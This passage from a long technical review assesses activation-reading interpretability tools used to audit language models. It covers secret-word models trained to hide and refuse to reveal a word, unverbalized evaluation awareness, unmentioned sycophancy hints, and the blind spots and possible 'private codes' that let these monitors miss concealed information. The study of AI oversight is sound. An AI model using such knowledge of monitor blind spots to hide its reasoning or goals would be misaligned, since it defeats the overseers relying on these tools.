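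The comparison also gives the descriptions two advantages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the examples that the autoencoder first learned from, so the verbalizer may have learned to characterize documents in ways that the original Qwen3-8B had not. Qwen3-8B also received eight sampled descriptions for every position, or 32 to 64 per document, each a separate attempt to interpret the text. A fairer baseline would train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of description from the text and give the judge the same number of them. If the verbalizer's descriptions still did better, the difference would be more likely to come from the activations.

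Bazzani and Mossing also designed a question that the text alone does not settle. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The mark was on the right answer for the first 30 questions and on a wrong one for the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they reran it without the misleading mark to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge had to decide whether it had, using the autoencoder's description at the final mark. Every prompt has the same structure, and the researchers matched errors caused by the mark with other errors on question difficulty, so recovering the prompt should help very little. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, which may mean that the activations contain little about what the model would have done without the misleading mark.

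### Ordinary behavior and the transcript

Implanted secrets make a reader's answers easy to check, but they may also be easier for it to detect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested readers on behavior nobody had implanted. Their CHIVE pipeline (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) looks for unexpected responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

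Each test item pairs a transcript with a claim that a certain edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurs. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points in true claims and by at most 15 in false ones. A predictor model estimated the probability that the claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

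| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. With Opus, changing the number of calls or token positions moved the result by −0.012 to +0.004 compared with the transcript alone, and every confidence interval included zero. The outcome was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

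The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The autoencoder's descriptions changed Opus's answer for 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly toward "no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but the transcript already showed these. For only 3 of 479 true claims did the descriptions state that one caused the other. A judge looking for weaker hints found at least one for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. The hints alone predicted the right answer with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on this subset. Adding them to the transcript-based prediction changed the AUC by 0.001, so almost all the information in the hints was already in the transcript.

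One failure may be due to the reader's own knowledge. When asked what kinds of goals streamers set, Gemma 3 27B looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, such as Ninja. Opus concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and lowered its probability for a true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorized explanation of a piece of code, and Opus raised its probability for a true claim from 0.25 to 0.72.

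Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools succeed on secret-word models because narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of an ordinary behavior is usually a feature of the prompt, so a reader that mentions the feature gives the predictor no new information. The predictor needs the connection between the feature and the behavior.

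They also looked for privileged access without using a reader. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, giving each model equal amounts of data about itself and about the other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Earlier research with the same pair found such an advantage on a narrower task, so whether models have privileged access is still an open question.

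The CHIVE result is limited evidence against readers. Most of the behaviors were simple, and anyone able to run the target model could have tried the edit. But auditors often use readers for questions that no edit cleanly settles, such as whether a model believed it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such findings often imply a causal claim, for example that a model would not have bypassed a permission check if it had considered doing so illegitimate. They regard readouts as only suggestive evidence for such claims.

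A text-only baseline is also possible for individual case studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described four odd behaviors whose causes their autoencoder helped identify. Karvonen and colleagues wrote descriptions of the behaviors without the causes and asked two Claude models, both trained before the Fraser-Taliente paper appeared, for their five best guesses at each cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behavior and both models. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. Most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, have no such comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much the activations added to the transcript.

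## When the information is there and the reader does not report it

A control gap of zero means that a reader does no better with the real activation than with the mean vector. This can happen because the activation lacks the information, in which case no tool could find it at that position, or because the reader fails to report information that is there, which another tool might find. Input ablation cannot distinguish these cases, so a zero gap alone does not show that the information is absent.

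### Positive controls

A positive control is a test that should succeed if everything is working. Removing the activation is a negative control, because the reader should then fail. Four kinds of positive control can help explain a gap of zero.

| Positive control | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the same activation | Something in the activation predicts the answer | Whether that is the fact itself or something correlated with it |
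| A second reader, given the same activation | The information can be put into words | Why the first reader failed |
| A probe inside the reader | The information reaches the reader's own computation | Whether the reader can turn it into text |
| An input whose content is known | The injection works, and the reader can report this content | Whether it can report anything else |

Researchers have to score a probe on examples it did not train on. With 20 activations of several thousand entries each, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if a coin toss decides each example's group.

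The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step is to normalize the final layer's vector h and multiply it by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

score of token t = W_t · norm(h)

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and ranks all the tokens by score. If "moon" comes third out of 150,000 tokens, the activation clearly points toward that word. A poor rank is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a middle layer may hold a fact in a form that only later layers convert into output.

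### Three tasks that an oracle failed

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles matched or beat specialized tools on most of their tests, many of which involved implanted secrets. In March 2026, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reported much less favorable results. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released oracle for Qwen3 32B on three tasks where recovering the text should not help, and it performed at or near chance on all of them. Only the sycophancy task had a probe for comparison.

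In the number task described earlier, the target model could not write out any reasoning. The oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even for 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues took the activations from halfway up the model and did not check whether they contained the answer. The model may not have worked out a long expression by that layer, or at all. That explanation is weak for 1 + 1, and a logit lens or a probe at the same layer could test whether the answer was there.

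In the missing-information task, the oracle almost always gave complete and incomplete puzzles the same verdict when the words were identical. It reported missing information for 59 percent of complete puzzles and 57 percent of incomplete ones. When the model continued an incomplete puzzle in its own words, the figure rose to 78 percent, but the oracle never identified the missing fact. The near-identical verdicts suggest that the oracle was responding to the words. They could also mean that the activations for a neutral phrase such as "That means we only need to" hardly reflect the missing fact. A probe could have tested this second explanation.

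Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on sycophancy using moral dilemmas in which a hint about the user's opinion flips the model's answer, while the model's reasoning never mentions the user. Their summary gives the oracle an AUC of about 0.55 for spotting the flipped answers, but their detailed results give 0.60 for this task and 0.55 for predicting whether the model would answer A or B. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77. This does not prove that the oracle missed something, because they scored the probe on its own training data, as they acknowledge. The model also answered B whenever there was a hint and A whenever there was none, so the probe may have detected the answer rather than the sycophancy.

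The test set also had only 20 prompts, ten with a hint and ten without. If each prompt contributes one score, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85. The result is compatible both with chance and with a reader as good as the probe.

The same oracle did pass tests with known content. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the target model's activations. At a strength of 0.15, the model's text was almost unchanged and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The oracle was also better at naming the words just before an activation than a language model that saw only the text at that position. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the language model. The injection of activations into the oracle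 was therefore working, and the failures on the three tasks need another explanation.

### How much a default answer explains

Bauer and colleagues blame the near-chance sycophancy result largely on a habit of answering "No". A constant preference for "No" leaves the ranking of the examples unchanged, so it can't explain a low AUC unless Jakkli and colleagues computed it from plain yes/no answers. Chance variation in a test with 20 prompts is at least as good an explanation.

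The reply fits the other two tasks even less well. In more than half of the puzzles, the oracle answered that information was missing, which is the opposite of defaulting to "No". The number task has no yes/no answer, although "10" is plainly a different kind of default. The equivalent check for that task would be to see where the right number ranks among the oracle's possible answers.

Bauer and colleagues offer a better explanation for some other failures: researchers gave the oracle too few activations. When they asked the original oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone and 2.10 with the last 50. This doesn't explain the sycophancy result, because the AUC of 0.60 came from activations across the model's whole response.

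They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, and these oracles usually matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Where a trained oracle matches the probe, an oracle not trained on that task fails because of its training, not because the activation lacks the information.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a scoring method that removes one kind of default. Its question is whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or in "deployment". The researchers ask it with the two options in both orders, take the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words each time, and average:

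score = ½ · [(s + r) + (s − r)] = s

Here r is the oracle's bias toward whichever option comes last, and s is what remains. A fixed bias toward the word "evaluation" would still be part of s but would not affect the AUC.

Newer oracles do better but still miss information. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B had an average AUC of 0.796 on five tests of misbehavior, including one with 1,500 sycophancy examples built on the scheme of Bauer and colleagues. The paper's own method, which trains the target model to answer questions about its behavior in a separate role, reached 0.907 on the same transcripts. This is a generous positive control because the target model had the full text and all of its own activations, while the oracle had only a few vectors, which may not have contained the same information.

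### Oracles trained on a model with a secret

The clearest case of a reader failing to report information that is there comes from Bersia and Gaintseva, who used the secret-word task with the words "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave". They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-8B for each word, giving 20 models in total. Two of the four were cooperative and gave hints without saying the word, while the other two were strict and refused attempts to extract it. In each pair, one model was trained only on secret-word data and the other on an equal mix of that data and ordinary chat.

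They then trained Activation Oracles on activations from these models, and a base oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, using otherwise the same training recipe and data. Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model's activations was especially bad at reading that model.

The table shows how often the oracles named the exact word for cooperative models trained only on secret-word data, averaged over the five words.

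| What the target model was doing | Base oracle (%) | Oracles trained on another word (%) | Oracle trained on the same word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Responding to an attempt to extract the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Processing a fixed reply, such as "I understand." | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

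Bersia and Gaintseva present 94, 71 and 35 percent as averages over all prompt types, but these numbers match the figures for the hint prompts alone. The next two types show the same pattern.

The base oracle is the most useful positive control. It received the same activations and named the word 94 percent of the time, so the information was present in a form that a reader can put into words. With the fixed replies, even the oracles trained on other words almost always failed. Training on any secret-word model evidently made an oracle worse at naming the word, and training on the same word made it worse still.

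The effect depends heavily on how the target models learned their secret. When half of the training data was ordinary chat, the three figures for hint prompts were 78, 73 and 66 percent. For strict models trained without ordinary chat, they were 44, 39 and 37 percent, and for "wave" the same-word oracle did slightly better than the oracles trained on other words. The large blind spot has therefore been shown only for cooperative models with very narrow training.

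A probe on the target models' activations identified the hidden word with at least 98 percent accuracy for every prompt type, including unrelated questions, where no oracle ever succeeded. This result is misleading on its own because the probe's training and test examples came from the same 20 models. As Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, the probe could have learned to recognize each model by some other trace of fine-tuning and match it to the right word. They also trained probes on one type of model and prompt and tested them on others, and report that the probes often transferred well. This test, which left out the unrelated questions, is better evidence that the activations represent the word.

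The logit lens can also mislead in the other direction, since a poor rank does not prove that a reader has nothing to find. Bersia and Gaintseva applied the lens to the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. For the cooperative "book" model with fixed replies, "book" ranked below 80,000th, no better than a random word, yet the base oracle named it 98 percent of the time. Some of those correct answers may have been default guesses, since "book" also appeared in the wrong models' readouts in an earlier experiment.

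### The word inside the oracle

Bersia and Gaintseva next looked for the missing word in the oracles' activations. On hint prompts, a probe on layer 33 of 36 correctly identified the target model's hidden word, out of five possible words, in 93 percent of cases for the "leaf" oracle and 94 percent for the base oracle. With about 60 examples per word, 93 percent accuracy means about 21 errors. Even if all of them were on "leaf" examples, the probe would have identified that word about 65 percent of the time.

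This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers averaged the activations over all the words of the oracle's answer. If the "leaf" oracle always wrote "tree" for the "leaf" model, the probe could rely on that word. The paper also reports that the vectors were injected at layer 18. If that is correct, information from them could not have reached layer 4 directly, yet the probe was right 98 percent of the time at layer 4. It must then have relied on the answer's wording or on the number of placeholders in the prompt.

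The table gives the hidden word's median logit lens rank at layer 33 of each oracle, on hint prompts for cooperative models. Lower ranks are better, and the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens.

| Oracle trained on | "book" | "flag" | "leaf" | "moon" | "wave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The "book" model | 97 | 1 | 171 | 2 | 7 |
| The "flag" model | 5 | 247 | 367 | 18 | 48 |
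| The "leaf" model | 34 | 13 | 8,788 | 29 | 47 |
| The "moon" model | 4 | 3 | 68 | 267 | 15 |
| The "wave" model | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 252 |

In every column, the oracle trained on that column's word gives it the worst rank. Reading across the rows would be misleading, because "leaf" is harder than the other words for nearly every oracle. The fine-tuned oracles ranked the word about as well as the base oracle did in the early layers and increasingly worse in the later ones.

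The best evidence that the oracles had access to the word comes from an experiment that modified them. The training that turns Qwen3-8B into an oracle adds a small set of weights to each layer. Bersia and Gaintseva switched off these weights in six layers at a time and measured the probability of the hidden word, using 20 hint responses per word. Switching them off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. For "leaf" it rose only from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the base oracle. Switching them off in the first six layers reduced the probability to nearly zero, probably because the oracle needs those weights to read activations at all.

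The injected vectors were the same throughout, so the trained oracle's middle layers must have been suppressing the word. But Bersia and Gaintseva tested each oracle only on its own word. Switching off those layers might make the "leaf" oracle more likely to write "leaf" for any target model, and testing it on the other four models would show whether it does.

They also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", so that a single set of activations contains both words. On hint prompts, the base oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The "leaf" oracle gave them 0.011 and 0.239, and the "moon" oracle gave them 0.069 and 0.143. Compared with the base oracle, each oracle's largest proportional drop was on its own word, which supports the blind spot. The paper also states that the "moon" oracle rated "moon" below "leaf", but 0.143 is higher than 0.069.

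### Learning to ignore a constant

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot in a separate study, and their results suggest that it depends on which model the oracle was trained on. They used small OLMo 2 models with either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model was consistently worse at detecting that preference than an oracle trained on a submarine model or an ordinary one. Likewise, submarine oracles were worse at detecting the submarine fixation. The effect held even for models that had acquired the same trait through a different training method. They also confirmed it on secret-word models based on Gemma 2 9B.

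One proposed explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in all of its training activations, because its training questions are about particular texts and a constant component doesn't help answer them. Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have a "leaf" component of 0 for most texts and 5 for texts about leaves. An oracle trained on these activations might mention leaves when the component exceeds 2.5. Now suppose that in a model whose secret word is "leaf", the secret adds 4 to this component in every activation. The values become 4 and 9, and an oracle trained on that model might set its threshold at 6.5. When the model is hiding its word, the component is 4, which is above the first oracle's threshold but below the second's, so only the first oracle reports it.

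Another possible cause is that the oracle inherits secrecy from the model it was built on. Fornasiere and colleagues can't exclude this, because they built each oracle from the model with the quirk. Bersia and Gaintseva report that they built every oracle from the original Qwen3-8B and changed only the source of the activations. Their oracles had no secrecy training to inherit, so their result favors the explanation based on a constant component.

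This matters for audits because developers usually want to examine behavior whose origin they don't know. If the behavior emerged during pretraining, they may have no earlier version of the model without it to train an oracle on. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how well an oracle works when its training activations come from the model under study. They tested only models that fully express the behavior, and an oracle might detect a weaker or less frequent tendency more easily.

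### Testing each concept separately

An average control gap can easily hide such a failure. Suppose a reader recovers 19 secret words 71 percent of the time and the twentieth 35 percent of the time. Its average is 69 percent, and it can score at most 5 percent on an empty input, so the gap is at least 64 points. If it recovered the twentieth word as often as the others, the average would be only about two points higher, which is much less than the uncertainty in the earlier worked example. A researcher has to report the result for each word and compare it with another reader's result for the same word, because some words are harder than others.

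The reader's confidence may not reveal the problem either. In one set of results for the "leaf" model, the "leaf" oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the base oracle's 0.80, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling ten answers and keeping those on which at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but discarded four fifths of the items. A wrong word with a probability of 0.86 would still pass this filter about 85 percent of the time.

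Testing the reader on a known input is a more direct check, if the input's signal is as weak as the one the researcher is looking for. In the invented example, the second oracle would correctly mention leaves when the "leaf" model reads a text about leaves, because the component is then 9. It would still miss the secret, for which the component is 4. Adding a concept to the activations at several low strengths, as Jakkli and colleagues did with their pirate vector, would show how strong a signal has to be before the reader reports it.

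## Which published readers have been tested, and how they did

No survey seems to report how often activation readers pass input-ablation controls, so this section counts results from a list of ten designs that turn activations into free text. Seven have known results with an empty input or a swapped activation. Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders passed by naming secrets that researchers had trained into the target models, which text inversion can't explain. Three others passed only on tasks where text inversion would be enough, and two failed.

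The list covers the best-known designs and a few recent ones, not a random sample, so it doesn't give a pass rate for the field. Some results may be missing only because nobody has looked them up.

### Rules for the count

A design can pass a control on one task and fail it on another, so each result in the table at the end of this section comes with its task. The labels mean the following:

- **Passed:** the real activation scored higher than the ablated one, and the gap is too large to be chance. Beating a ceiling that no ablated input can exceed also counts. Many papers give no confidence interval, and in those cases a large gap over many examples is enough.
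- **Text suffices:** the reader passed, but recovering the target model's input text would have been enough to pass.
- **Failed:** the comparison showed no clear gap in favor of the real activation.
- **Not run:** the paper that introduced the design contains no such control.
- **Not checked:** the count has no result, and one may exist.

In the text-only column, a design passes if it beats a model given the text but not the activation. The injection-scale column has no pass mark, so it describes what happened when researchers varied the scale.

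Most of these results appear in earlier sections. The others come from two tools that use adapters, a set of models trained to explain themselves, and a direct comparison of autoencoders with an Activation Oracle.

### Removing the adapter's output

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) introduced UAV, whose 64-embedding adapter was described earlier. The adapter first learns to produce embeddings from which a frozen reader can reproduce the source text. Then the adapter and a small set of weights added to the reader train on about 950,000 questions and answers about texts of up to 64 tokens.

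The researchers compared the full system with several reduced versions:

- The original reader, given only the question, did poorly, especially on factual questions.
- Adding the output of an adapter with random weights did not help it.
- The trained reader without the adapter's output did much better than the original reader on classification-style questions. It remained far behind the full system on facts and on the gist of a text.
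- Another version trained on activations paired with the wrong texts.

The trained reader without its adapter is the closest of these to an input ablation. Its scores show that the reader learned in training to answer some questions from their wording and the usual form of the answers. The gap on facts and gists is good evidence that the full system uses its input, but it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from losing that input. Removing the adapter's output also removes 64 positions that were present in every training prompt, so the reader may do worse partly because the prompt is unfamiliar. Training on mismatched pairs avoids this problem. The paper plots the scores of all these versions but doesn't list them.

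The random adapter is a weaker control than it appears. The researchers attached it to the original reader, which had never learned to use an adapter's output, so the result doesn't show how the trained reader responds to noise.

A zero vector would be easy to test in this design. The adapter first multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a bias, so a zero vector would produce the same 64 embeddings every time. The prompt would keep its normal length, and any difference between examples would have to come from the question.

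The comparison with other trained readers also suggests that classification questions are a poor test. On activations from Qwen3-4B, UAV, the Activation Oracle and LatentQA scored 0.272, 0.270 and 0.264 on classification, but 0.233, 0.129 and 0.200 on facts. These are ROUGE-L scores, which are higher when more of the answer's words appear in the same order as in the reference answer. One would expect near-identical classification scores if much of the score came from the question and the style of the answer.

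Word overlap can also hide large errors. One source text reported that Syria had redeployed some of its security forces in Lebanon. UAV's answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep Palestinian refugees out. Many of the words match, but the actor and the event are wrong. When two language models graded 50 factual answers each against the source, 64 to 70 percent scored at least 3 out of 5 for topic, but only 24 to 30 percent scored that high for detail. A control gap measured by word overlap could therefore come mostly from answers matching the source's topic.

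### A floor without any text and a ceiling with all of it

Zhao and colleagues ran no input ablations on AVPO, the system from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that reconstructs the source text and lets a second model answer from the reconstruction. They did not test it with a zero, random or swapped vector, or vary the injection scale. They did report that fewer than 1 percent of its reconstructions exactly matched that of another input. This shows that the text depends on the activation only if the system always writes its most likely text, because sampled reconstructions can differ by chance.

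Their tests on unfamiliar kinds of text include a floor, which is the score without any context, and a ceiling, which is the score with the original text. The two test sets are 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of notes about fictional patients. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better in the column for made-up names.

| Answers based on | Intent of request | Patient's name right | Name made up | Age within two years | Sex | Main complaint |
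|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| LatentQA | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| AVPO after preference training | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| No context (floor) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
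| Original text (ceiling) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All the readers score far above the floor on the intent of a request and on the patient's complaint. They also score well below the ceiling, as expected, because every question is about the source text and each reader had only one activation. After preference training, AVPO did no better than the floor on the patient's sex, though the earlier version was right 96 percent of the time.

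Measuring the floor is different from testing a trained reader with an empty input. Without context, the answers contained no made-up names, whereas UAV, the Activation Oracle and LatentQA made up a name for at least 87 percent of patients. Those readers would probably keep guessing if given an empty input, and some guesses would be right.

UAV scored 8 percent on names and LatentQA scored 9 percent. Both scores are above the floor of zero but could come entirely from a default answer. The summaries describe only ten patients, with 25 sentences for each, so if every sentence about a patient uses the same surname, a reader that always gave one of these surnames would be right 10 percent of the time. Both readers called Ms. Montgomery "Ms. Smith", and another of the patients is a Mr. Smith. Giving the same readers a mean vector would test whether the scores come from a default answer.

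### Models trained to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually careful version of the empty-input control in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained explainers, which are readers that answer questions about a target model's internal workings, and retrained them with parts of the input missing. (This is a different group from the one that created PersonaQA.)

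One task was to predict the result of an experiment on the target model. The model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace its activations at one token, in a block of neighboring layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the model's answer changes and what it becomes. It receives the original sentence, the token position, the layers, and the average of the copied activations, which enters as a single vector at the explainer's embedding layer.

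The table gives the percentage of explanations that were exactly right.

| Target model | Full input | Without the activation | Without the layers | Without the token position | Full input, other model as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 41.7 |

Removing the activation lowered the score by 4.1 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. Each score has a standard error of 0.4 points for Qwen and 0.7 for Llama. If the scores are independent, the 95 percent intervals for the drops are about 3.0 to 5.2 points and 1.5 to 5.3 points, so both exclude zero. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, but removing the layers changed the scores by only about 1 point, which suggests that this variation is small.

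The explainer without the activation was trained separately, so this comparison gives a fairer estimate of the activation's contribution than blanking out the vector in a finished reader. The activation added little to the score, since the explainers kept more than 90 percent of it without the activation.

Even the remaining 3 to 4 points could come from text inversion. According to its training formula, the explainer does not receive the second sentence, so the vector may help just by revealing that this sentence was about Rome, from which the explainer can infer that the new answer is probably Italy.

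The last column of the table tests a proposal by Li, Guo and colleagues that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than another model trained for the same job. Each model did explain itself better than the other did, by 9.9 points for Qwen and 6.9 for Llama. But even without the activation, each model explained itself better than the other did with it, and kept more than half of its advantage. This is probably because an explainer built from the target model can predict the target's answer by completing the sentence itself.

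They also trained explainers to describe directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, using sparse-autoencoder features and their labels. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict where the direction is active, as a correlation multiplied by 100. On whole activations, which were not part of the training, the 8B explainer scored 49.7. The best of five SelfIE attempts scored 43.3, and copying the label of the most similar training feature from the same layer scored 40.7. An explainer built from the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.6, which rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained the map between the two models' activations. A good part of the smaller model's lead therefore came from receiving vectors in a familiar format.

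Barez and colleagues use the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the broader claim that a model can access facts about its own computation that outside observers can't reliably infer from its behavior. They also cite a negative result in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) than that of other models.

### An autoencoder and an oracle on the same lineups

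*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the most direct comparison of the two leading designs. It tests whether someone reading a description could tell a true statement about a conversation from a false one, using Anthropic's released autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and the released Activation Oracle for Gemma.

For each of about 95 real conversations with a chatbot, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one false version changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. A separate judge model received a description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account.

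The control gives the judge a description from another conversation but leaves the accounts unchanged. Both readers had fixed prompts, so this is equivalent to swapping the activation. The control is necessary here because the accounts themselves contain clues. All the rivals are edits of the same original, for instance, and a judge may be able to work out which one that is. The researchers therefore report how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covers:

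gain = (AUC − AUC with swapped evidence) ÷ (1 − AUC with swapped evidence)

The AUC here is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. These are the results for Qwen.

| What the judge read | Wording of the true account | AUC | AUC with swapped evidence | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7 |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8 |
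| Autoencoder's description | Original | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0 |
| Autoencoder's description | Paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5 |

The autoencoder passes because both of its gains are statistically significant, though the 12 percent gain is small. For Gemma, the gain was 26 percent with the original wording and 25 percent with the paraphrase. The Activation Oracle's descriptions of Gemma gave the judge a gain of 19 percent, and lists of tokens from the logit lens gave at most 7 percent.

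The test conditions were not ideal for the oracle. It received a single activation, usually from a layer it had not been trained on, and the request "Describe this text.", which was not one of its training questions. The 19 percent figure doesn't show how well it would do if asked about the accounts directly.

The task was much easier when the false accounts came from other conversations. The judge reached an AUC of 0.857 with the Qwen autoencoder's descriptions and about 0.5 when the researchers swapped the descriptions. The descriptions therefore identify the conversation but give the judge little help in telling true details from false ones. This resembles Lek and colleagues' finding that explanations can distinguish similar texts even though most of their specific claims are wrong.

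The reader may have done poorly on details because they are missing from the activation, or at least hard to extract. One activation near the end of a conversation can't be expected to hold everything in the transcript. A linear probe on the same Qwen activations had a gain of 17.3 percent with the original wording but only 4.9 percent with the paraphrase, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Another possible explanation is that the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a private code. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "Paris" for activations that represented London, and "London" for those that represented Paris. If the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap, the fraction of variance explained would stay the same, but anyone who read the descriptions would be misled. The paper proves the general version of this argument, so no reconstruction score can guarantee an accurate description.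 It found no sign of a private code in Qwen's case, because Gemma's reconstructor could use Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage with Gemma's descriptions, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

### A hint that no description mentioned

The same paper includes a task where a probe shows that the information is present. The target model answers multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, and each prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. The hint changes the model's answer in some cases, and in others it points to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so the only way to tell them apart is to rerun the model without the hint.

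The judge has to decide whether the hint caused the answer. A model that knows the subject can often guess, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. That shortcut alone gives a gain of 57 percent for Qwen. The researchers therefore also scored the questions where every hint was wrong, since the shortcut doesn't help there.

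A probe on the activation just before the answer separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, depending on the question set. The researchers chose this position because the Qwen probe did best there, which may inflate the Qwen figures. They used the same position for Gemma without searching again.

None of the autoencoders' descriptions at that position (465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma) mentioned a hint. The Qwen descriptions covered the question, its topic and the act of answering, and they gave the judge no gain. A smaller model that checks whether one text implies another had a significant gain of 7 percent on the wrong hints, but this was one of many tests and the researchers did not correct for that. With the logit lens or the Activation Oracle, no gain exceeded 5 percent.

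The autoencoders did not report this information, although the activation contains it. An auditor would want a reader to find this kind of fact. The autoencoders may still mention the hint at other positions, which the researchers did not test.

### The results for ten designs

Predictive Concept Decoders, another recent design, are on the list without any checked results.

| Reader | Empty input | Random vector | Swapped activation | Injection scale | Text-only baseline |
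|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Not checked | Not checked | Failed: invented people | Works in a narrow range | Failed: factual questions |
| SelfIE | Used to score single words only | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| LatentQA | Not checked | Not checked | Failed: invented people | Not checked | Failed: factual questions |
| Activation Oracles | Passed: secret words. Failed: censored topics | Passed: secret words | Passed: secret words. Failed: missing information | Doubling helped slightly | Passed: secret words. Failed: ordinary behavior |
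| Trained adapters | Text suffices: Wikipedia topics | Not checked | Not checked | Less sensitive than untrained readers | Not checked |
| Natural language autoencoders | Text suffices: reconstruction | Not checked | Passed: secret words. Text suffices: similar texts. Mostly failed: effect of a hint | Sensitive | Passed: secret words. Failed: ordinary behavior |
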